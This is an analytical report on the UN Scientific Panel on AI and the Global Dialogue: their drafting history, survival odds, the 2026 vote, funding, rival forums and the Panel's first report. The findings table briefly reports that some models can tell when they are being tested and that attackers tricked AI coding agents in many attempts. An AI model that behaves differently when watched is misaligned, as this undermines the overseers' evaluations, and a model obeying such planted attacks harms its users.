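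None of the clauses that let members withdraw, amend the treaty or reinterpret a vague mandate was associated with longer survival. Negotiators spend a lot of effort on these clauses, which are meant to help an organisation cope with change, and the researchers had expected organisations with such flexibility to live longer. Majority voting was associated with a higher risk of death for about the first ten years, and with longer survival only after that. Wars between members and economic decline had no clear effect.

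Staff size had the clearest link with survival. Debre and Dijkstra's model estimates how much a given feature multiplies an organisation's risk of dying in any year. For the period since 1945, the coefficient for having more than 50 staff is −2.22, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.11 (*e*^−2.22). A large organisation therefore had roughly a ninth of the risk of an otherwise similar small one. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on few deaths. With a standard error of 0.86, the 95% range for the multiplier is about 0.02 to 0.59. Even a multiplier of 0.59 would mean a 41% lower risk.

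The link between small staffs and failure may not be causal. Governments give more staff to organisations they value, and they would presumably keep those organisations anyway. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown causation. Missing data may also exaggerate the link. Exact staff numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organisation as small if the historical literature did not mention a sizeable staff, so some forgotten organisations may have had more staff than the record shows.

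In the sample, only four organisations with large staffs closed. German rearmament ended the Rhineland Commission, the Second World War ended the League of Nations, and the end of the Cold War finished Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. The fourth was the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it. This is an uncomfortable precedent for the AI bodies because their field is changing faster than informatics did and governments can already choose among several other venues.

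Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, also found that major organisations cease to exist at much lower rates than minor ones. The Panel and the Dialogue are minor by any measure of staff size.

### How far these samples apply to UN panels

The larger count excluded bodies created by other international organisations, because such bodies may begin and end for different reasons. The Panel and the Dialogue are both bodies of this kind. Debre and Dijkstra included only organisations with at least three member states and their own secretariat. The Panel has no member states, and no government has to ratify anything or pay dues to keep it going.

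Having a parent organisation probably matters most for the finding about staff. UNSCEAR and the IPCC have lasted for decades with secretariats well below the cut-off of 50, under which these statistics would predict fragility. Their parent organisations provide offices, payroll and legal standing, so they can survive a bad year. The AI bodies have the same protection, but it is weaker when the parent is short of money, as the UN now is.

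Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that an international organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave, though the departure of a dominant regional power can also prompt reforms that keep the organisation going. But no government can formally leave the Panel without leaving the UN. A government that loses interest will instead stop sending senior people and money, which would not count as an exit in any of these datasets.

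The samples also generally leave out bodies that governments agreed to but never set up, because an organisation usually enters the data only once it exists. The panel on antimicrobial resistance, which still has no members after two years, shows that such failures can happen. The AI bodies are already past that stage, which is a modest point in their favour.

Survival is a weak sign of influence. The IGF and the STI Forum have each met every year for a decade or more, but it is still hard to identify what governments did differently because of them.

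### What makes governments use an assessment

Researchers study influence by comparing cases instead of using large counts. The best-known work comes from the Harvard-based Global Environmental Assessment project. Mitchell et al. (2006), in *Global environmental assessments*, conclude from the project's case studies that an assessment's influence depends on salience, credibility and legitimacy. An assessment is salient if it answers a question that someone has to decide. It is credible if its users trust the science, and legitimate if they think the process was fair to their interests and views.

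Users make these judgements, so the same report can do well with one group and badly with another. *Information as Influence*, by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, argues that an institution affects those judgements through its rules on who takes part, its framing of the problem and the topics it covers. For example, a government that had no part in choosing a report's questions may doubt the report even if every scientist accepts it.

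*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, by Cash, Clark and colleagues, examines systems for managing water, farming research, fisheries and El Niño forecasts. It describes thresholds that a source of advice has to reach for each of salience, credibility and legitimacy. If this is right, a very credible report cannot make up for being irrelevant. The three attributes can also conflict. For example, letting officials comment on a draft may make it more relevant and legitimate to ministries but less credible to some scientists.

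This research explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. Salience is hard to measure separately from influence, because people tend to call a report relevant after a government has used it. The research also sets no threshold for how much of each of the three attributes a panel needs. The attributes are still useful for finding a panel's weak point, which for the AI Panel is salience, because no decision depends on its findings.

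Peter Haas, the political scientist who argued for keeping science independent of policy, is best known for the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and broadly agree on what to do about it. He argues that governments listen to such a network mainly when they face an unfamiliar problem and do not know what their interests are, often after a crisis, and that the experts have a lasting effect once some of them work inside ministries. Haas developed the idea partly from efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, where the governments that had given marine scientists a role in administration became the strongest supporters of pollution control.

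AI fits part of this account well, because many governments are uncertain how it will affect them and officials need help understanding it. But AI researchers disagree about how serious the largest risks are and what governments should do, so they are not yet an epistemic community in Haas's sense. The Panel might help them reach some agreement, but it cannot supply a shared policy programme because it is not allowed to recommend policies.

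### A worked base rate

How likely is the Panel to find a public body that relies on its findings? The record of similar panels gives a rough starting point. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, devised a rule for estimating a probability from a few cases:

probability of success = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any cases are observed, so its initial estimate is 50%. Each new case moves the estimate towards the observed rate. The rule's main benefit is that it never gives 0% or 100% after a handful of cases.

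Success here means having a regular official user, a public body that repeatedly relies on the panel's findings when it makes decisions. Of the seven panels compared with the AI Panel so far, the one on nuclear war is excluded because its report is not due until 2027, which leaves six. UNSCEAR succeeds because the IAEA regularly relies on its findings. The World Ocean Assessment, the Global Sustainable Development Report, GPAI and the International AI Safety Report have no comparable user, and the panel on antimicrobial resistance counts as a failure for now. One success in six cases gives an estimated chance of success of (1 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 25%.

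That figure is a rough estimate. Under Laplace's assumption, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 5% and 52%. Six cases are enough to rule out the idea that nearly all such panels find a regular user, but not much else.

The estimate also depends on which cases go into the reference class and what counts as success. The table repeats the calculation for several classes and adds a looser test, which requires only one recorded use in a public decision, strategy or programme. Four of the six panels pass it: UNSCEAR, the ocean assessment, the sustainable development report and the Safety Report.

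| Reference class | Cases | With a regular official user | Laplace estimate | With any recorded use | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six panels | 6 | 1 | 25% | 4 | 63% |
| Only those that have published | 5 | 1 | 29% | 4 | 71% |
| Only UN panels that have published | 3 | 1 | 40% | 3 | 80% |
| Only published panels whose experts approve their own reports | 3 | 0 | 20% | 2 | 60% |
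| The six panels and the IPCC | 7 | 2 | 33% | 5 | 67% |
| The six panels, the IPCC and five other expert bodies | 12 | 4 | 36% | 7 | 57% |

Of the five other bodies in the last row, the commission on electromagnetic fields and the food security panel pass both tests. The 1986 advisory group on greenhouse gases, the agricultural assessment of 2008 and the panel that reviewed the response to COVID-19 fail both.

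The estimate depends more on the definition of success than on the choice of reference class. Under the strict definition, it ranges from 20% to 40% across reference classes, whereas changing the definition for the same six panels moves it from 25% to 63%. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about these panels and still give very different odds that the AI Panel will succeed, because they define success differently.

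### Choosing the reference class

A narrow class contains cases more like the AI Panel, but fewer of them. The panels closest to it in design are those whose experts approve their own reports, and only three exist. None of the three succeeded, so the 20% estimate depends heavily on Laplace's starting assumption. A wide class has more cases but mixes very different bodies, notably the IPCC, whose first report governments were awaiting for a treaty negotiation.

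Widening the class of bodies also adds famous successes. Pearce and Mahony (2023) describe how the IPCC's success prompted governments to establish IPBES and researchers to call for similar bodies on other subjects, including antimicrobial resistance. People looking for a model start with the panels they have heard of. They have usually heard of a panel because it was influential, and few people study panels whose reports went unread.

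Edwards and Goh list about 30 health panels, so the table leaves many out. If ten more panels were added and none had a regular official user, the widest class would have 4 successes in 22 cases, and the estimate would fall from 36% to 21%. These ten failures are hypothetical, and some of the uncounted panels have probably done well. But an error of this size is plausible, and it would more than cancel the increase from widening the class.

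The 25% estimate from the six panels is a sensible starting point, but it should not be treated as a forecast for the next two or three years. The rule behind it does not account for time, and UNSCEAR has had seven decades to become useful to regulators. The AI Panel's chance of having a regular official user by 2029 should therefore be lower than its chance of ever having one. A single recorded use can come much faster, as it did for the International AI Safety Report in California, and many more governments are now writing rules on AI.

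## What governments drafted, said, voted and paid

The governments that will review the Panel and the Dialogue in 2027 have shown much of what they want from both bodies. Their drafts are better evidence of this than their speeches, because they had to make concessions to agree on a text but not to praise a new body. Funding would be better evidence still, but few governments have offered any.

### From the first paper to the final text

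The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, sets out what Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, had heard from governments. In that version, the Panel would have looked ahead to changes in AI, issued early warnings and started research on gaps in countries' capacity. A selection committee would have overseen nominations, and the Dialogue could have suggested subjects for the Panel to assess. Governments dropped all of this before August.

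The zero draft, the first full draft, followed on 19 March. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), it split the Panel into two groups. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee the reports, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to them. The advisers would serve in a personal capacity, so governments would help choose the Panel's members but would have no say in what it wrote.

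The first revision, of 15 May, came closest to giving governments a formal role. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the Assembly that would meet twice a year. The Plenary would discuss the Panel's work, offer input and decide when and where the Dialogue met. It would elect ten of the 20 members of an Independent Appointment Committee from governments' nominees, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. The committee would then choose the Panel's 40 members.

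This plenary would have been much weaker than the IPCC's. CADE mentions no power to approve an outline, accept a report or negotiate a summary. Even the draft that gave governments the most control seems to have left out the power that most distinguishes the IPCC.

Three weeks later, a new draft dropped both the plenary and the appointment committee. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the draft also no longer named the UN bodies that would supply the secretariat. Oweke suggests a reason in the Council on Foreign Relations article. UN bodies compete for a shrinking pool of donations and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at each other's expense, so governments wanted UN staff to handle administration and stay out of the Panel's decisions.

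| Draft (2025) | Who chooses the experts | Governments' channel to the Panel | What the Dialogue leads to | Review of both bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General (20 experts) and Assembly (40 advisers) | Electing the advisers | A co-chairs' summary | Required |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them elected by governments | Plenary on AI, twice a year | A declaration adopted by the Assembly | Required |
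| Revision 2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends, Assembly appoints | One exchange a year in the Assembly | A chapter on AI in the Compact review | Required |
| Revision 3, 24 June | As in revision 2 | Up to two exchanges a year | An Assembly resolution on AI governance | Optional |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As in revision 2 | Up to two exchanges a year | A negotiated declaration | Optional |
| Final text, 26 August | As in revision 2 | Up to two exchanges a year | Common understandings | Optional |

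Governments changed their minds most often about what the Dialogue should lead to. Three drafts would have had it end in a negotiated text, and each time governments weakened or removed that provision. According to CADE, the resolution proposed in revision 3 was contentious. Some governments evidently want negotiations, since the idea kept coming back, but their opponents have prevailed each time so far. A mandate to negotiate further is therefore an unlikely result of the 2027 consultations.

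The review clause also changed. Up to revision 2, the Assembly had to review both bodies. From revision 3 onwards, it "may" consider whether their terms continue. This made the review optional but also mentioned for the first time that the bodies might not continue. On balance, the change supports the reading that both continue if the Assembly does nothing. But participants at a July meeting, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), thought the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more, although the resolution convenes it every year.

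### Military uses, nationality and conflicts of interest

The exclusion of military AI grew broader with each draft. In revision 2 of the UN General Assembly text, the drafters only recalled that the Compact's commitments applied to the non-military domain. In revision 3, they added that the resolution itself did not cover military development or use of AI. In revision 4, they extended the exclusion to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do, and governments kept that wording.

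Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that limiting the Panel to non-military AI could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses, some of which affect human rights. The Panel has since partly worked around this limit. Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel had left out military applications, but that its report would address how criminals and terrorists could also use AI for cyberattacks.

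The drafters took three attempts to settle the limits on membership. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that revision 3 allowed no more than two members of the same nationality and barred UN employees. In revision 4, the drafters replaced nationality with affiliation, so the limit applied only to members with the same employer. The final text includes both limits.

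The US and China each have two members, the most allowed. Together they have a tenth of the Panel's seats but about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to Panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. The nationality limit does less to restrain American companies. Both American members are academics, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, so the four members whom Oweke counts at large US technology companies must be of other nationalities. The affiliation limit applies to each employer, not to the industry as a whole.

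Governments also changed the rule on conflicts of interest from draft to draft. The zero draft required experts to disclose them, revision 2 only encouraged disclosure, and revision 3 required it again. Revision 3 also added a rule that voluntary contributions must be public. Oweke reports wide agreement that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies, so the weaker wording in revision 2 may have come from cutting the text quickly.

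### What the two sides wanted

In the main dispute, according to Oweke, developing countries sought a channel for governments and richer states opposed it. This account comes from one side, but France, on the other side, has partly confirmed it. In June 2026 the French representative told the Assembly that the Panel's complete independence was an absolute prerequisite, and that France had worked for it when governments were settling the Panel's terms.

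The Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries, said it was not in a position to support Revision 2, according to Global Partners Digital. The G77 wanted arrangements that put governments first and helped developing countries write their own AI policies. Civil society groups disliked the draft for nearly the opposite reason. Global Partners Digital called it a "clear regression" because it left the choice of experts to states and gave other participants a smaller part in the Dialogue.

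The next draft came out a week after that criticism and mostly responded to the G77. It had a second yearly exchange with the Panel, longer passages on building capacity, and new references to high-performance computing and open AI models, but it did not bring back the plenary. Developing countries seem to have accepted more attention to the subjects they cared about instead of control over the Panel. When the Assembly adopted the final text, Iraq, speaking for the G77, said that nobody should mistake the group's "considerable flexibility" for giving up its priorities, according to the UN record. The G77 could therefore reopen the question of a government channel in 2027.

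Oxford researchers proposed a compromise in April 2025 in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). The Assembly would elect an advisory council of 40 member states for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four reserved seats, and by custom the leading AI countries would always be members. The council would approve the list of experts and the annual report.

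The experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council (27 states) voted to change it. Any state could record its dissent in a footnote. Morse and colleagues chose voting over the IPCC's consensus because the Panel has to report every year. They modelled the council partly on the governing bodies for civil aviation and nuclear energy, which have 36 and 35 member states. The council would also have been about as large as the group of governments that actively take part in IPCC approval sessions.

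Under the Oxford plan, no single state could have blocked a report, which would have avoided the kind of deadlock that now holds up the IPCC's timetable. But the IPCC's consensus rule also protects scientists, because one government that sides with them can stop all the others from distorting a finding. Under the plan, 27 of the council's 40 governments could have overruled the experts. The G77 has just over two-thirds of the UN's members, and the same share of the council would give it about 28 seats, enough to rewrite a report alone. The bloc rarely agrees on everything, but richer states had an obvious reason to object.

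Governments also turned down a more ambitious role for the Panel. The AI Policy Lab (2025) proposed that the Panel advise policymakers on regulation, whether or not they asked for advice. The drafters ruled this out in revision 2 by adding the word "non-prescriptive".

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The US let the resolution on the AI panel and dialogue pass by consensus on 26 August 2025. It could have demanded a vote, as it did at the same meeting on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that resolution. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already opposed international bodies creating frameworks for AI governance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

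The US took a harder public position the next month. It stayed away from the Dialogue's launch in New York, though Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in a UN debate that the US rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

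When the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts reached the Assembly, the US asked for a recorded vote. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against (the US and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (UN, 2026). The other 72 members did not vote, which is hard to interpret because states miss Assembly votes for many reasons. Russia, China and the main US allies all voted in favour.

The US representative called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She also said the US would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Associated Press. Most of her criticism does not fit the Panel, which cannot regulate anything.

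Her complaint that the selection had not been transparent has more merit. Three UN offices reviewed the candidates, and the Assembly could only accept or reject the resulting list as a whole. Ukraine objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated, because of his reported links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. It could not vote against Neznamov alone, so it abstained on all 40 members, even though it had joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel. The appointment committee in revision 1 might have dealt with such objections before the list reached the Assembly.

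Supporters of the Panel wanted different things from it. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, asked the members to uphold scientific excellence and independence. The UK asked them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted capacity-building to be a core issue, and Iran said developing countries must be heard and benefit from impartial scientific guidance. The G77 and China welcomed the list and said the group had always wanted a transparent and merit-based selection (*Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026).

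The vote is a good sign for the survival of both bodies. When the US forced governments to choose, only one sided with it. If it demands a vote on continuation in 2027, or on new members in 2029, it will probably lose again.

### The June exchange with the co-chairs

On 19 June 2026 the Assembly held its first exchange with Bengio and Ressa. This exchange is what remains of the channel developing countries wanted. Four groups of states and about 30 governments spoke. UN Transcripts' automatic transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), contains no US speaker.

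Governments disagreed most clearly about whether the Panel should make recommendations. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones. Kenya and the Philippines also expected recommendations. But India, also a G77 member, wanted the Panel to avoid policy prescription and keep strictly to its mandate. Switzerland also said that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's role. Bengio answered that the Panel would not make any, because doing so would quickly politicise it.

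Many developing countries are thus asking for something that the resolution they supported rules out. This is a risk for the Panel, because these countries supply most of its votes and may lose interest if its reports only describe problems they already know they have. The Panel could help them without telling any government what to do by providing evidence on which policies have worked elsewhere. Ressa said the Panel had discussed a brief on how to evaluate the effectiveness of AI governance instruments.

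European governments asked more about method. The EU asked how the Panel would keep its members' employers out of its deliberations, and suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, from labour markets to cybersecurity. The UK, which had asked for published procedures four months earlier, asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how it would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report. Ressa said the Panel had cited that report and relied on its synthesis.

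Some states wanted to protect their authority. Egypt wanted member states to keep the central role in AI governance decisions, and Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, stressed each state's sovereign right to set its own policy. Russia wanted the Panel to cover only non-military AI, but also asked what would keep AI under human oversight as systems begin to improve themselves.

South Korea's remarks matter more than most because it will co-chair the 2027 Dialogue and the consultations on common understandings. Its representative wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven" and asked the Panel to establish where there is a case for global governance, and why. South Korea therefore seems likely to accept a modest text and to need persuading to seek a more ambitious one.

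The exchange is a weak but not negligible channel for governments. It resembles the plenary in revision 1, but without the power over appointments. Each country had three minutes, and the co-chairs answered some questions and asked for others to be sent in writing. Nobody had to act on the answers. But a ministry that wants to question the Panel has to read its work first, which is part of what makes the IPCC's government review useful.

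### Who pays

Revision 2 already limited the secretariat to "existing resources", and nobody managed to change this in the later drafts, so neither body has a budget of its own.

The Panel's preliminary report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. It gives no amounts, according to Tech Policy Press. The founding resolution requires contributions to be public but does not specify whether this includes their size. Without the amounts, nobody outside the UN can tell whether the Panel has enough money for one more report or for its whole term, or how much it depends on any one donor.

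A yearly report by 40 experts, with a few in-person meetings, probably costs more than the nuclear war panel's $300,000 over three years and much less than the IPCC's $9 million a year. Most of the governments that praised the Panel in June could easily afford that.

But funding is already a concern. In February, Spain offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid in April. Bengio told the Assembly that the meeting had been vital to finishing the report on time, and asked governments to fund more like it.

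China has repeatedly praised the Panel but is not on its list of donors, and has never been on the IGF's. Britain, which pays for the International AI Safety Report, is not on the Panel's list either. No member of the G77 has given money, though many could not easily afford to. The Panel's political support comes mainly from developing countries and its known funding from a few rich ones, so it could lose the support or the funding without losing both.

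The Dialogue is cheaper to run because it lasts two days and meets alongside other UN events. Both bodies depend on how many staff the next Secretary-General assigns to them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that a new Secretary-General cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but could give it a lower priority. The same applies to the Panel.

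### Rival venues

In the six weeks around the Geneva meeting, governments and companies also met in several other forums, most of which could offer them something the UN bodies cannot.

| Venue | Who takes part | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit in Évian, June 2026 | Seven rich democracies, the EU and invited partners | Leaders met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others |
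| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the US | Secure supplies of chips and minerals, with planned grants of $1 million to $50 million |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories, led by China | Cooperation on AI development, with a permanent organisation planned in Shanghai |
| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 heads of state, UN officials and company executives | Regular contact with the heads of Nvidia and Amazon, among others |

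Some governments active in the UN process have also joined Pax Silica, a US-led arrangement for chips. Costa Rica, which co-led the UN negotiations with Spain, joined in June 2026. So did El Salvador, less than two weeks before co-chairing the first Dialogue, and Germany, one of the Panel's donors. These governments evidently see no conflict between Pax Silica and a UN forum for discussion. But senior officials have limited time, and a government that needs chips or investment will probably send its most important people to the venue that can supply them.

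The AI for Good Global Commission is a more awkward rival because it comes from inside the UN system. The head of the ITU launched it with Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce the day after the Panel released its preliminary report. The ITU also supplies staff to the Panel and the Dialogue. The commission's first priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people still offline, so its work overlaps only partly with the Dialogue's. But it gives company executives a UN platform where they sit as members alongside presidents, which the Dialogue cannot offer. Oweke described this kind of competition between UN bodies.

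Leading developers can also take their most sensitive evidence to the US government. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release. The companies have no comparable arrangement with the Panel, so the Panel will probably learn about new models mainly from published work.

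The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that the UK would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The UN's own advisers had wanted the UN to take on incident-sharing, but governments removed it from the plans for the Dialogue, so the G20 could end up handling it instead. The G20 includes both the US and China but leaves out most developing countries. If its members agree on a text in 2027, governments may have less reason to put effort into the UN's common understandings. They might also copy parts of the G20 text into those understandings, which would be easier than negotiating from nothing.

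Chatham House concludes that the Dialogue cannot compete with Pax Silica or the Chinese-led organisation, or constrain the countries behind them. It expects the Dialogue to be most useful to everyone else, by making different countries' rules and tests compatible. This seems right, and the work is worthwhile, but the Dialogue would still fall well short of meaningful participation by the leading states and companies.

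### Earlier cases of US opposition

The nuclear war panel and GPAI are partial parallels to the US position. The nuclear war panel started work despite opposition from nuclear powers, and the US joined GPAI after resisting the original plan. The IPCC is not a parallel, since the US helped to create it.

The closest match is the IGF, which the US first opposed and then took part in, while making the important decisions elsewhere. US behaviour towards the AI bodies looks increasingly similar. In June, a State Department official said the US opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", Nextgov reported. In July, the US took part in the Geneva Dialogue at working level, and Katie Strickland, an adviser from Kratsios's office, spoke for it.

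The US had a reason to accept the forum in Tunis, because it was the mildest of several proposals. In 2025, no comparable plan for UN control of AI was close to adoption, so the US had less to gain from a compromise. The US has also been more openly hostile this time. Eight days after the February vote, Kratsios repeated in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In a UN document on military AI, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive".

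Some of this hostility has little to do with AI. The US ordered its withdrawal from 66 international bodies a month before the vote, and it had opposed the resolution on the Commonwealth of Independent States partly because it thought such texts wasted the UN's time. A different US administration might reverse the policy fairly easily. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, and the Panel members' terms end on 11 February. The Assembly may therefore have to choose their successors while the US position is changing.

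Until then, US opposition is unlikely to close either body. It is more likely to reduce their funding, the attention they get from senior officials and their access to what American companies know about their own systems.

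## The Panel's first year of work

US opposition has not slowed the Panel. It first met on 3 March 2026, published a preliminary report on 1 July and added a thematic brief on 21 September. The preliminary report came out ten months after the founding resolution, whereas the IPCC's first report took about two years. But the Panel has not explained how it reaches its conclusions, and no public authority seems to have based a decision on them yet.

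### Members and staff

The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries in five weeks in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations FAQ. The Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only the US, China and Germany have two members each.

Some members work or have worked for AI developers. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joëlle Barral, a senior research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). These members know how companies build and test models, which is hard to learn from published papers, but their employers have a stake in the Panel's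 conclusions.

All 40 members have the UN status of "expert on mission" and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Only rules on conflicts of interest can deal with a member who owns shares in an AI company, because that member could favour the company without being instructed to.

The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names 21 people in the secretariat, without indicating how many work on it full-time. Nine are rapporteurs from five parts of the UN system. Another three, from the United Nations University, helped with drafting and editing. They answer to the Panel on content and to the university only on administration, a sensible safeguard. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat and handles its fundraising.

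### How the Panel wrote its first report

The members met in person for three days and online more than 60 times. According to a United Nations transcript, Ressa told journalists at the launch that they had written the report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran only through May.

The preliminary report mentions no outside review before publication. It describes itself as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, which was apparently still to come. The schedule left no time for governments to comment, but a few outside readers could probably have caught some mistakes. For example, according to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but according to the chapter on the economy, roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. One chapter also states that 99% of deepfake videos target women and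 girls, while an earlier passage makes a similar claim only about deepfake pornography.

Neither mistake affects a main conclusion. But the IPCC's false claim about Himalayan glaciers was also a detail in a long chapter, and the Panel appears to have no procedure for correcting errors.

### Findings in seven domains

The Panel's central finding is what it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but by the time researchers have collected it, it may be too late to act. The table gives one finding from each of the report's seven domains, with a limit or gap that the Panel acknowledges.

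| Domain | Example of a finding | Limit or gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | The length of some software tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months | Many tests are now too easy, and some models can tell when someone is testing them |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | A guided AI tutor helped pupils in Türkiye more than an ordinary chatbot did | Gains depend on local staff, languages and infrastructure |
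| Economic implications | Employment of Americans aged 22–25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers | Danish data show almost no effect, and most studies cover rich countries |
| Security, systems and environment | Attackers tricked widely used AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts | No standard exists for measuring AI's environmental effects |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive | Researchers know little about how individual conversations add up to effects on society |
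| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Developers optimise models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages | Evidence on long-term effects is only starting to appear |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist | Few of them come with any measure of whether they work |

The tutoring study is a good example of evidence that doesn't prescribe policy but that an education ministry could use directly to choose between two products. In a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary pupils, those with a standard chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than pupils without AI, and those with a tutor designed to give hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the pupils who had relied on the standard chatbot underperformed, and the hint-giving tutor reduced that harm.

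The passage on translation is similarly practical. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In June, developing countries asked the Panel for something they could act on, and these passages come closer to that than the general warnings do.

### Confidence and disagreement

The Panel has to record where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. It does this well for AI's effects on the economy. Some forecasters expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others expect it to raise economic output by 5–7% in the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and workers' share of income falls towards zero. The Panel attributes these differences largely to different assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and how much new work appears,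 and lists the question among those that scientists cannot yet answer.

Its treatment of AI's future capabilities is weaker. The chapter on AI science describes the field as advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems" without giving a probability. Bengio was more careful at the launch, where he called self-improvement one plausible scenario among several and said he was agnostic about when it might happen.

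The report also has no scale of confidence. IPCC authors use terms with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. The Panel uses "may", "could" and "likely" without defining them. Its warning that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is compatible with a chance of 1% or of 50%, which would justify very different policies.

According to its disclaimer, the report represents a broad consensus and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, quote this as "no member endorses every point", which is stronger than the original. The original wording still lets any member reject any sentence, and readers cannot find out which sentences were rejected or by how many members. That is hard to reconcile with Ressa's description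 of the report as "the minimum we all agree on".

This matters most when a government quotes a single finding, because an opponent can reply that half the Panel may have disagreed with it, and nobody can check. A government that objects to a sentence in an IPCC summary can have its view recorded, but the Panel has no visible way for its scientists to record their objections.

The Fudan commentary praises the members for reaching a high degree of consensus so quickly. Tucker and colleagues object to this quick consensus because they think the Panel smoothed over disagreements it should have shown. Their argument is stronger, because forty people from many disciplines who agree within six weeks have probably settled on general wording in some places.

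### Does the report recommend policies?

At the launch, Bengio again defended the rule against recommendations. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as a warning.

The preliminary report does not always keep to this. The Panel calls a move from content moderation to system design "the most urgent governance shift required" and writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. Both are policy judgements, even if most members share them. The Panel also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, a suggestion that favours the UN, which created the Panel.

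The Panel suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help" countries that cannot build advanced AI alone. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, published by Tech Policy Press, treats the fund as the Panel's proposed response to concentration and criticises it on that basis. India and Switzerland, which had asked the Panel in June to avoid prescription, could fairly object to these passages, though many other developing countries would probably like more of them.

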